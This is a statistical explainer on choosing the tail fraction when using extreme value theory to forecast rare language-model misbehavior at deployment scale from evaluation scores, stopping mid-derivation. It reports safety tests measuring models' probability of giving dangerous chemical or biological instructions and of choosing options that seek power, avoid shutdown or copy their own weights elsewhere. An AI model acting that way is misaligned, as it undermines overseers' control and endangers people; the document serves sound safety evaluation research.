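# Choosing the tail fraction when extrapolating rare AI misbehavior rates from evaluation scores

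## How evaluation scores are extrapolated to deployment scale

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually runs it on a set of test queries and checks the answers for misbehavior, such as instructions for making a poison or a false statement about which tools the model used. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's plain-language account of its research, contrasts the thousands of examples in a test set with the billions of queries that a model may process each day after release. OpenAI (2025) reported that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day.

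A developer can extrapolate from evaluation to deployment by measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure, then using the queries that come closest to project how bad the worst queries will be among the millions or billions in deployment. This method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events more severe than any yet recorded. The projection depends on how many of the highest measurements the developer includes.

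### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a model answers 1,000 test queries once each and none of the answers is bad. Medical researchers face the same situation when a drug trial finds no case of a rare side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer, 2007) gives the usual rule: after N observations without an event, the upper 95% limit on the event's probability is about 3/N, which comes from solving (1 − q)^N = 0.05 for q. For 1,000 clean answers, the limit is 0.3%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a rate into a number of failures by multiplying it by the query volume. At a billion queries, the clean test is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to about three million failures.

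A larger test can detect rarer misbehavior, but it can still miss failures that would occur in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the next answer in past ChatGPT conversations. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at roughly 0.003%. A behavior at that rate would still occur 75,000 times in 2.5 billion messages. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) consider a case where one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous. A test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of containing one, while a deployment of ten billion contains about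 a hundred.

Testers can instead oversample the queries most likely to cause failures and then correct for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work. Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately provoking many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. Extrapolation avoids this because it can work from queries that have not yet produced a failure.

### A probability for each query

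A single pass or fail result gives little information about how often a query produces a bad answer. If one query produces a bad answer once in a hundred tries and another once in a million, both will almost certainly pass a single try, although the first is ten thousand times as risky. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment that collected 100 answers for each combination of model, prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Every model failed some of the time on fixed prompts, and even at temperature zero about 5.5% of answers were failures. The estimated failure rates were near zero with only a few samples and stabilized only after a moderate number.

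*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) assigns each query an elicitation probability p, the probability that a sampled answer to that query shows the behavior being tested. When the behavior is producing one specific sentence, testers can compute p from the model's output probabilities in a single pass. Otherwise, they have to sample many answers and count how many show the behavior.

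The forecast uses a transformed version of p, the elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones. For p = 0.01, −log p is 4.61, the logarithm of 4.61 is 1.53, and the score is −1.53.

| Elicitation probability p | Elicitation score ψ |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −2.22 |
| 0.01 | −1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |

The score rises with p, so it ranks the queries in the same order, but it has no upper or lower limit. Converting back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) always gives a number between 0 and 1, so extrapolating a line through the scores never gives a probability above 100%. The scale is uneven, though. Raising the score from −2.22 to −1.53, a step of 0.69, multiplies the probability by a hundred, while raising it from 0.37 to 4.60, a step of 4.2, does not quite double it. When the probability is small, a small error in the forecast score can therefore cause a very large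 relative error in the probability.

### Ranked scores and the one-in-n quantile

An evaluation has m queries, a deployment has n, and R is the ratio n/m. The analyst sorts the m scores from highest to lowest and estimates the survival function S, the share of all queries whose score exceeds a given value. The usual estimate of S at the i-th highest score, which Schwarzer and Niekum also use, is i/(m + 1). With 1,000 scores, this implies that about 1% of all queries score above the tenth highest and about 0.1% score above the highest.

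The one-in-n quantile, Q(n), is the score that one query in n exceeds. With 1,000 evaluation queries, Q(100) lies near the tenth highest score and Q(1,000) near the highest. Q(1,000,000), the level that matters for a deployment of a million queries, lies above all the observed scores.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) predicts deployment risk from evaluation scores without assuming a shape for the tail. If S(τ) is the share of queries that score above τ, the chance that the worst of n queries scores above τ is 1 − (1 − S(τ))^n. The paper estimates S from an evaluation set. In a test on 7,725 queries, with 30% used for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment, the formula reliably tracked the results, but the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set. Above the highest evaluation score, the estimate of S is zero, so the formula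 returns zero however large n becomes. Estimating the chance of higher scores requires a model of the tail.

The analyst must also assume, as Jones and colleagues do, that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. Whatever statistical method is used, this assumption would fail if users changed their habits or attackers adapted to the model.

### The three shapes a tail can take

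The central result of extreme value theory concerns the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold. For a very wide class of distributions, those amounts follow nearly the same formula once the threshold is high enough, and the formula allows only three kinds of tail. One falls off slowly, like a power law. Another falls off exponentially, and the last stops at a finite upper limit. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the formula, the generalized Pareto distribution. For a threshold u, the share of exceedances that lie more than x above it is approximately

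(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here the scale σ sets the units, and the tail index ξ sets the shape. A positive ξ gives the power law. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), the exponential tail. With a negative ξ, no exceedance can be larger than −σ/ξ. The table compares one tail of each kind, all with σ = 1.

| Tail index ξ | Share of exceedances above 1 | Share above 2 | Share above 5 | Level that one exceedance in 10,000 passes |
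|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 25% | 8% | 198 |
| 0 | 37% | 14% | 0.7% | 9.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1.98 |

The tails look fairly alike close to the threshold, where most of the data lie, but at the one-in-10,000 level the largest value is a hundred times the smallest.

Choosing a threshold is the same decision as choosing k, the number of highest scores to use, because a threshold just below the k-th highest score leaves exactly k exceedances. The tail fraction is k/m. Since a share k/m of queries exceeds the threshold, one query in n corresponds to one exceedance in kR, and the formula gives

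Q(n) ≈ u + (σ/ξ)[(kR)^ξ − 1]

or u + σ log(kR) when ξ = 0. In the exponential case, then, the forecast score rises along a straight line as the logarithm of n grows. Jones and colleagues assume this case for their Gumbel-tail method, which fits a straight line to log survival against the ten highest scores. Their reason for expecting it is an analogy: a model's loss in training falls along a similar curve as computation increases, and searching through more queries is a little like more optimization. This makes the assumption plausible and no more.

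Even when the theory guarantees an exponential limit, the data may be far from it. Belzile and Davison give the example of the normal distribution, whose exceedances approach the exponential form so slowly that in practice the tail index is negative. A straight line through the top of a normal sample will overshoot if extended far enough.

### Why five scores are too few and 500 too many

In a hypothetical model, one query in ten scores above −2.5, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of about five in a million. Above that score, the tail is exactly exponential with σ = 0.3. Between the median query and that score, the survival function falls twice as fast, as if σ were 0.15. The one-in-a-million query then has a true elicitation probability of 0.68. An analyst who has 1,000 scores but doesn't know these facts assumes an exponential tail, estimates σ as the average amount by which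 the top k scores exceed the threshold, and extends the fitted line to a million queries.

| k | Estimate of σ, with standard error | Forecast p for the one-in-a-million query, one standard error either side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 ± 0.13 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 0.54 to 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.18 ± 0.01 | 0.19 to 0.28 |

With k = 5 the estimate is right on average, but it averages only five numbers, so a fresh evaluation set could move the forecast from 0.30 to 0.89. This sensitivity to the sample is called variance. With k = 500 the variance is nearly gone, but about 400 of the 500 scores come from ordinary queries, whose scores bunch more tightly than the dangerous ones. The line is therefore wrong in a way that a fresh sample of the same size would repeat, an error called bias. Here the bias makes the forecast too low, and it would make the forecast too high if the ordinary scores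 were more spread out than the dangerous ones. The k = 500 forecast is the most precise in the table but also the least accurate, and an analyst could not tell this from its narrow range. Of the three choices, k = 50 does best, though only someone who already knew the true tail could see that from the table.

Also estimating the tail's shape, ξ, makes the forecast noisier. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the large-sample standard error of this tail index as (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. For a truly exponential tail (ξ = 0), that is 0.45 at k = 5, 0.14 at k = 50 and 0.04 at k = 500. With k = 50 and R = 1,000, the correct forecast lies 10.8 scale units above the threshold, but it moves to 5.5 if ξ is estimated one standard error too low and 25.6 if one too high. Belzile and Davison advise using at least 20 or so exceedances to fit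 the generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the sample size. Fixing ξ at zero, as the Gumbel-tail method does, removes this noise, but zero may be the wrong value.

More data improve the estimate only if the analyst chooses k appropriately. If the evaluation grows from 1,000 queries to a million and the analyst still uses the top half of the scores, the range in the last row of the table narrows around 0.23, although the true value is 0.68. Keeping k at 5 instead avoids this bias, but the noise never shrinks. For the estimate to approach the true value, k has to grow so that the noise averages out, while k/m has to fall so that the threshold rises into the part of the tail where the formula holds. Belzile and Davison therefore reject rules that keep a fixed proportion of the sample. Setting k to the square root of m would meet both conditions, using about 32 scores out of 1,000 (3.2%)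 and 1,000 out of a million (0.1%). Many other rules would also meet them, because the theory specifies only the direction in which k and k/m must change.

### Three forecasts from one tail

Jones and colleagues use the extrapolated quantiles to forecast three quantities. One is worst-query risk, the largest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries, which they forecast by converting Q(n) from a score back to a probability. The actual maximum varies between deployments. By the formula for the worst of n queries, it exceeds the exact Q(n) about 63% of the time, so even a forecast based on the exact Q(n) is too low more often than too high.

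Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a cutoff, such as 0.5. To forecast it, the analyst finds the deployment size at which the extrapolated quantile reaches the cutoff and divides one by that size.

The last quantity, aggregate risk, is the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior when the model answers each of the n queries once. If the queries produce the behavior with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, aggregate risk equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation, drawing from the observed scores for ordinary queries and from the extrapolated tail for rarer ones. Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce the behavior. For example, if each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million probability, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

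In the invented model, a deployment of a million queries has a worst-query risk of about 0.68 and contains about seven queries above the 0.5 cutoff. It also produces about 220 bad answers, most of them from queries that fail only occasionally, so the aggregate risk is nearly 1. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would still find no bad answers about four times in five.

A poor choice of k distorts some of these forecasts more than others. With k = 500, the analyst forecasts a worst-query risk of 0.23, about a third of the true value. Using the same fitted line, the analyst forecasts that queries above 0.5 occur once in 63 million, about 450 times less often than the true rate of one in 141,000.

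## Anthropic's forecasts from the ten highest-scoring queries

Jones and colleagues based every forecast on the ten highest-scoring queries (k = 10), whether the evaluation had 100 queries or 1,000. They compared the forecasts with up to 90,000 further queries, mostly using elicitation probabilities that they could compute exactly. With exact probabilities, the only noise in a forecast comes from which queries were sampled for the evaluation. They tried no other value of k, but they varied the evaluation size, m, so the tail fraction k/m ranged from 10% down to 1%, which gives some evidence about how far into the tail a fit should begin.

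### A forecast worked by hand

To make a forecast with the Gumbel-tail method, the analyst uses ordinary least squares to fit a line to the ten highest scores and their estimated log survivals, log(i/(m + 1)):

log S = aψ + b

Least squares picks the a and b that minimize the squared gaps between the line and the ten log survivals. The slope a is negative, since higher scores are rarer. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

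Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The corresponding equation in the paper has log n − b in the brackets, which is a sign slip.

Suppose we test the earlier hypothetical model, whose tail is exactly exponential with σ = 0.3, on 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores are −0.98, −1.21, −1.38, −1.47, −1.60, −1.62, −1.70, −1.73, −1.74 and −1.79. The highest score corresponds to an elicitation probability of 7% and the tenth to 0.25%.

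The estimated log survivals run from log(1/1,001) = −6.91 for the top score to log(10/1,001) = −4.61 for the tenth. The ten scores average −1.522 and the ten log survivals average −5.398. For each point, the analyst multiplies the deviations of the score and the log survival from their respective averages. These products sum to −1.732 and the squared score deviations sum to 0.624, so the slope is a = −1.732/0.624 = −2.775. The line passes through the point given by the two averages, so the intercept is b = −5.398 − 2.775 × 1.522 = −9.62.

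For a million queries, log n is 13.82, and the forecast score is (13.82 − 9.62)/2.775 = 1.51. Converting this score back to a probability gives p = exp(−exp(−1.51)) = 0.80.

| Deployment size n | Forecast score | Forecast p | True p for the one-in-n query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.15 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.51 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.83 to the score, which divides −log p by 2.3. Because this factor is constant, Jones and colleagues describe the relationship as a power law, in which −log p is proportional to n^(1/a), here n^(−0.36). With the misprinted sign, the forecast score for a million queries would be 8.4 and the probability 0.9998.

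The forecasts are too high because the ten scores in this sample happen to be more spread out than the true tail. The top score has the most influence on the slope. If that query's elicitation probability had been 4% instead of 7% (a score of −1.15), the forecast for a million queries would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.72. The line fitted to the actual scores also predicts that one in 42,000 queries has an elicitation probability above 0.5, over three times the true frequency of one in 141,000.

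### Reasons to expect a straight line

A forecast for a million queries based on a test of 1,000 assumes that log survival stays linear over another three powers of ten. Jones and colleagues give two reasons to expect this.

The more specific argument is an analogy with training, in which the log of a model's average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the log of computation. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct text, and −log p is the same kind of quantity for a harmful answer. If searching through more queries acts like more training, the log of −log p might also fall in a straight line against log n. The elicitation score is the negative of that log, so the highest score would rise in a straight line, as it does when the tail is exponential.

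The argument's weak step is its comparison of training to random search. Each training step improves on the previous step's model, while the worst of n queries is the most extreme of n independent draws. No known mechanism makes both follow the same law. Jones and colleagues offer the argument as intuition for one possible relationship.

Their other argument rests on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, a basic result of extreme value theory. For a wide class of distributions, the maximum of many draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three limiting distributions, which match the three kinds of tail. The exponential kind corresponds to the Gumbel distribution, with survival function

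S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For large x, the inner exponential is small, so S(x) is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β. A distribution whose maxima tend toward a Gumbel inherits this behavior far enough into its tail.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three limits applies to elicitation scores. For example, if no query could raise the probability of a harmful answer above 0.9, no score could exceed 2.25, but a line fitted to lower scores would eventually predict higher ones. Even a Gumbel limit doesn't guarantee a straight line at practical sample sizes. The normal distribution has a Gumbel limit, but its tail still curves at those sizes.

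Jones and colleagues compare the Gumbel-tail method with a baseline that takes the mean and standard deviation of all m scores, treats the scores as draws from a normal distribution and forecasts the expected maximum of n draws. They call this baseline the log-normal method because normally distributed scores imply that −log p has a lognormal distribution. Both methods are compatible with a Gumbel limit, so the theorem is no reason to prefer one over the other. The methods assume different shapes and also rely on different data; the Gumbel-tail method fits the top ten scores, while ordinary queries largely determine the log-normal fit.

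### Tests on requests for dangerous information

The misuse tests covered 19 substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries intended to extract instructions, using a version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing. They discarded queries that contained a key word of the answer, then computed the exact probability that the model under test would reply with one particular sentence of instructions. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024, and the base models from which Anthropic trained them.

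The probability of one specific sentence leaves out the many other sentences that would convey the same information. For some tests, Anthropic instead used the probability of the key word, given the query and the earlier words of the sentence. This gives larger probabilities, but it corresponds to an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer. In a smaller test, Anthropic repeatedly sampled complete answers.

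To test forecasts of worst-query risk, Anthropic divided each set of queries into as many non-overlapping pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as would fit. Evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries, and deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000. With 100,000 queries, at most nine pairs fit when the deployment set has 10,000 queries, and only one fits when it has 50,000 or more, so forecasts for the largest deployment sets were tested the least.

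Anthropic measured error as the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual probabilities, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the log-normal method, or factors of about 50 and 250. The probabilities themselves differed by less than 0.02 on average, but only because the probability of producing one exact sentence is usually tiny.

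Across all these sizes, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual worst-query risk. The other 28% missed badly. Even if every forecast in the first group had been off by the full factor of ten, the rest would need an average error of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,500, to produce the overall average of 1.7. Most forecasts were usable, but a developer with a single evaluation set couldn't tell whether its forecast was one of the bad ones.

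Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten, but only for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The 72% figure covers the whole range of sizes, including evaluations of only 100 queries. The 86% figure therefore applies only to extrapolations of R = 100 from one of the larger evaluations.

Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecasts 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues compare both figures with 50%, the share they would expect from an unbiased method. But the Gumbel-tail method forecasts the one-in-n quantile, which the actual maximum exceeds about 63% of the time. Its tendency to forecast too high is therefore stronger than the comparison with 50% suggests, and part of that tendency comes from how the method fits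 its line.

Anthropic also used 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer in a deployment. It simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries by drawing repeatedly from the available ones. The average log error was 1.3 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.5 for the log-normal. The Gumbel-tail method's error rose slowly with deployment size, from 1.14 at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000.

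### Tests on misaligned actions

Jones and colleagues also ran tests that involved no attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its purposes. The prompts combined 21 domains, such as sales and medicine, with 15 tones and various levels of detail. The model was then asked two-option questions in which one option was misaligned: 41 about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability of choosing the misaligned option, and m and n were numbers of system prompts.

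The average log error for worst-query risk on individual questions was 0.06 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal method. These errors are far smaller than in the misuse tests, but much of the difference is due to the higher probabilities here. Once an evaluation has found a system prompt with a probability above 0.5, the worst query in a larger deployment can be at most twice as risky. On questions where the evaluation had found no such prompt, which are the ones where a developer would need a forecast, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28, a smaller relative advantage for the Gumbel-tail method. Its forecasts on individual questions were too low 24% of the time, compared with about 90% for the log-normal method.

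The Gumbel-tail method lost most of its advantage over the baseline when Jones and colleagues combined answers to ten questions into a single score, using the mean, the geometric mean or the minimum probability. Its log error was 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the baseline, but its absolute error was slightly larger, at 0.07 compared with 0.06. Combining several answers may bring the scores closer to a normal distribution, which would favor the baseline.

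Both sets of tests used queries or system prompts that a model had written to a template, and real traffic is more varied.

### Evidence about the choice of ten

Because k is fixed at ten, the tail fraction shrinks as the evaluation grows. The table gives the log errors for worst-query risk in the misuse tests, averaged over the nine deployment sizes.

| m | Tail fraction when k = 10 | Gumbel-tail log error | Log-normal log error |
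|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 5% | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 2% | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.34 | 2.33 |

The Gumbel-tail error falls by a third, while the log-normal error barely changes. Jones and colleagues conjecture that a larger evaluation is more likely to reach the part of the distribution where the extreme tail dominates, which is where a straight line should fit best.

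But a larger evaluation also shortens the extrapolation, because the deployment sizes stay the same. Comparing forecasts with the same R separates the two effects. At R = 100, the Gumbel-tail error is 2.15 for m = 100, 1.84 for m = 200 and 1.71 for m = 500. For m = 1,000, the closest available ratio is R = 90, where the error is 1.21. Since k and R barely change across these four cases, the improvement suggests that starting farther into the tail helps.

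Part of this improvement may come from how the error is measured. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a given error in the score produces an error in log p roughly proportional to the size of log p. The larger deployments contain riskier queries, for which log p is closer to zero, so the same error in the score produces a smaller error in log p. This effect cannot be the only influence, because the log-normal error rises from 2.10 to 2.51 across the same four cases.

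The forecasts of behavior frequency separate noise from bias more directly. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts from the key-word probabilities, using cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9, and only when fewer than one query in m exceeded the cutoff. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each substance. They measured the error of each forecast, and also averaged the logarithms of the forecasts over all the evaluation sets and measured the error of that average.

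| m | Gumbel-tail, single forecasts | Gumbel-tail, averaged | Log-normal, single forecasts | Log-normal, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 3.31 | 3.07 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 3.46 | 3.20 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 3.80 | 3.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 4.04 | 3.93 |

Averaging many forecasts cancels variance and leaves bias. Across all evaluation sizes, it cuts the Gumbel-tail error from 0.80 to 0.38, or from a factor of 6.3 to 2.4. About half the error of a single forecast is therefore variance, as expected when fitting a line to ten points. Averaging reduces the log-normal error only from 3.66 to 3.45, which is still a factor of almost 3,000. That error is nearly all bias, because the normal curve describes ordinary queries closely but puts dangerous ones far too low, whichever queries the evaluation contains. The log-normal error also grows with m, partly because larger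 evaluations leave only rarer behaviors to forecast.

The averaged Gumbel-tail error is 0.40 when the ten scores are the top 10% of the evaluation and 0.37 when they are the top 1%. For these probabilities, going ten times farther into the tail barely reduced the bias, while the noise from using only ten scores remained large. An analyst with 1,000 queries might therefore have done better with k at 50 or 100 than at ten. This evidence is indirect because the rows of the table cover somewhat different sets of behaviors, and Jones and colleagues did not compare these values of k.

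The misaligned-action tests gave similar results. For behavior frequency on individual questions, the Gumbel-tail log error was 1.05 at m = 100 and 1.03 at m = 1,000, so the smaller tail fraction barely reduced it. As before, averaging roughly halved the error. For worst-query risk on the same questions, however, the error fell from about 0.07 to 0.04 as m grew. Ten scores may therefore be reasonable for an evaluation of 100 queries but too few for one of 1,000, depending on the behavior and the quantity being forecast.

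### Testing a forecast on held-out queries

All these experiments fit a line to a small share of the available queries and check it against the rest. A developer can run the same kind of test, called a back-test, on its own evaluation set. With 1,000 scores, it would proceed as follows:

1. Choose 100 of the scores at random and set the other 900 aside.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest of the 100 and forecast the one-in-900 quantile.
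3. Compare the forecast with the highest of the 900 scores. The second highest can serve to check the forecast for 450 queries, the third highest the forecast for 300, and so on.
4. Repeat with new random splits and look at both the average error and its spread.

The extra ranks in step 3 follow Schwarzer and Niekum, who use one deployment set to check forecasts for many deployment sizes. In some of their experiments, they average the error over 200 random splits of each set. Such splits are not independent tests, because the highest of the 1,000 scores falls in the held-out part 90% of the time, so most splits have the same held-out maximum. The spread across splits shows how much the forecast depends on which queries are used in the fit, but not how much the maximum would change in a new sample.

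The back-test can't reproduce the real forecast's tail fraction either. Ten scores are 1% of 1,000 but 10% of 100. Keeping the fraction at 1% would leave a single score, and fitting a line requires at least two. The back-test could therefore fail because the top 10% includes too many ordinary queries, even if the top 1% would give a good forecast.

A back-test on a tenth of the data extrapolates by a factor, R, of about 10. Forecasting for a million queries from 1,000 requires R = 1,000. A good result at R = 10 is only weak evidence that the longer forecast will be accurate, because slight curvature in the tail matters more as the extrapolation gets longer.

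Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations from the mean. Scores at the one-in-10 and one-in-100 levels are 1.28 and 2.33. A straight line through them predicts 3.37 at the one-in-1,000 level, where the true value is 3.09. The back-test would have to detect this overshoot of 0.28. The real forecast uses a line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels, which predicts 5.38 for the one-in-a-million query. The true value is 4.75, an overshoot of 0.63.

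The smaller overshoot would be hard to notice. For a perfectly exponential tail with k = 10, m = 44 and n = 891, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate a root-mean-square forecast error of about 3.2 times the scale σ. Between the one-in-10 and one-in-100 levels, a normal tail behaves roughly like an exponential one with σ = 0.45, so chance alone would often produce errors of more than one standard deviation.

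Forecasting farther out also magnifies errors in the slope. In the example worked by hand, the line pivots around the average of the ten points, at a log survival of −5.4. A forecast for 10,000 queries extends the line 3.8 units past that pivot, and a forecast for a million extends it 8.4 units. The same slope error therefore moves the forecast score 2.2 times as far for a million queries as for 10,000. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that even with a perfectly straight tail, the method's average overshoot at k = 10 grows from 0.79σ at R = 10 to 2.26σ at R = 1,000.

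In an experiment on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and increasingly so over longer extrapolations. They used the forecasts to choose which query-writing model, a cheaper or a more expensive one, would find a riskier query on a fixed budget. Their forecast-based choices were right in 63% of 223 settings, against 54% for always making the more common choice. They were right 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of a hundred. In the main misuse tests, by contrast, the log error at m = 1,000 was about the same at R = 10 as at R = 90. This is somewhat reassuring about moderate extrapolations, but none of those worst-query tests went beyond R = 900.

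A back-test also cannot measure the effect of rare kinds of query that are missing from the whole evaluation set, because they will be missing from every split.

Developers can use the back-test to reject a forecast, and can make it more demanding by scoring more queries. With 100,000 scores, they can fit on 1,000 and test an extrapolation of R = 99 at the tail fraction that the real forecast would use. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing after release, using the highest elicitation probability so far as a running measure of risk and refitting the line as queries arrive. Each refit starts from a larger m, so the remaining extrapolation gets shorter.

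## Hill plots on samples whose tail is known

One way to choose k is to compute an estimate for every possible k, plot the results and look for a range where they stay roughly constant. Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, proposed the estimator that analysts most often use for this, and the graph of its value against k is called the Hill plot. With simulated data, the analyst knows the true tail and can check which part of the plot gives the right answer and how convincing the other parts look.

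### Applying Hill's estimator to evaluation scores

Hill's estimator is for positive observations with a power-law tail, in which the share of observations above x is c·x^(−1/ξ) for large x. If X(1) is the largest observation, X(2) the next largest and so on, the estimate of ξ from the top k is

H = (1/k) × [log(X(1)/X(k+1)) + … + log(X(k)/X(k+1))]

Hill assumed that the power law holds exactly above some threshold and made no assumption about the data below it. H is then the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of ξ that makes the observed data most probable.

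Elicitation scores cannot go straight into this formula, because many of them are negative. But exp(ψ), which equals −1/log p, is always positive. If log survival is a straight line in the score, log S = aψ + b, then writing x for exp(ψ) gives

S = e^b · x^a

This is a power law with ξ = −1/a. An exponential tail in ψ with scale σ thus gives exp(ψ) a power-law tail with ξ = σ, although ψ itself has a tail index of zero. The lecture notes *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* mention the reverse, that taking logarithms of power-law data gives the Gumbel case.

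Since the logarithm of exp(ψ) is just ψ, the estimate simplifies to

H = (average of the k highest scores) − ψ(k+1)

where ψ(k+1) is the next score down. This is the average excess that served to estimate σ in the hypothetical model with k = 5, 50 and 500. Adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

The ten scores from the forecast worked by hand allow k = 9. The top nine average −1.492 and the tenth is −1.79, so H = 0.298, close to the true 0.3.

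### The matching forecast

For an exponential tail, Q(n) lies σ log(kR) above the threshold. Taking ψ(k+1) as the threshold and H as the estimate of σ, and writing R as n/m, gives the forecast:

Q(n) = ψ(k+1) + H log(kn/m)

On the scale of exp(ψ), this is the quantile estimator that Belzile and Davison attribute to Weissman (1978). For the ten scores and a million queries, the forecast score is −1.79 + 0.298 × log 9,000 = 0.92, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.67. The true value is 0.68, and the least-squares line gave 0.80. Hill's estimator is also less sensitive to the top score. Lowering the top query's probability from 7% to 4% reduces its forecast score by 0.17, compared with 0.39 for least squares.

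The near-perfect forecast is still mostly luck. H has a standard error of about ξ/√k, and the forecast multiplies it by log(kn/m), so the standard error of the forecast is about

H log(kn/m)/√k

The threshold ψ(k+1) is also uncertain, but its error, about H/√k, adds little. In the example, the standard error is 0.90, and one standard error either side of the forecast gives probabilities from 0.37 to 0.85.

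With m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the standard error is 2.2H at k = 10 and 0.9H at k = 100. If H is 0.3, an error of that size multiplies or divides −log p by 1.9 at k = 10 and by 1.3 at k = 100. Using ten times as many scores would normally cut a standard error by a factor of 3.2, but here it cuts it by only 2.4 because the forecast starts from a lower threshold and extrapolates farther.

### How quickly a tail approaches a power law

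These standard errors assume an exact power law, and most tails only approach one. If exp(ψ) has a power-law limit, then as t grows the one-in-t quantile satisfies

Q(tx) − Q(t) → ξ log x

so that making a large deployment x times larger adds a fixed amount to the worst score. Second-order regular variation is a condition on how fast this happens. It requires the gap between the two sides to behave like

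A(t) · (x^ρ − 1)/ρ

where A(t) shrinks roughly like t^ρ and the second-order parameter ρ is zero or negative. At ρ = 0, the fraction becomes log x.

For a smooth tail, the graph of Q(t) against log t has slope ξ + A(t) at the one-in-t level, so A(t) is the difference between the slope there and its final value, ξ. Going ten times deeper into the tail shrinks that difference by a factor of 10 when ρ = −1 and by a factor of 3.2 when ρ = −0.5. When ρ = 0, the difference shrinks more slowly than any power of t.

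Many results use a narrower class of tails, named after Hall and Welsh, whose survival function is

S(x) = C x^(−1/ξ) · (1 + D x^(ρ/ξ) + smaller terms)

with ρ below zero. The first factor is the power law and the D term is the leading correction to it. For these tails, A(t) is a constant times t^ρ, the constant being ξρDC^ρ.

Drees, de Haan and Resnick note in *How to Make a Hill Plot* (2000) that almost all textbook distributions with a power-law tail meet the second-order condition. For Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, ρ is −2/ν, and for the log-gamma distribution it is 0. The Pareto distribution does not meet the condition because it is an exact power law, with no deviation from a power law to shrink.

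### The best k for a known tail

The bias of H comes from the slopes beyond the threshold. With k scores, the threshold lies near the one-in-m/k level. Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, express the bias as a weighted average of the slope error A at all deeper levels, with weight 1/v² on the level v times as deep as the threshold. For a Hall–Welsh tail, A at that level is A(m/k)·v^ρ. Integrating v^(ρ−2) from 1 to infinity gives 1/(1 − ρ), so

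bias = A(m/k)/(1 − ρ)

The variance is about ξ²/k. Writing A(t) = βt^ρ, the mean squared error (the variance plus the squared bias) is

ξ²/k + β²(k/m)^(−2ρ)/(1 − ρ)²

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best k:

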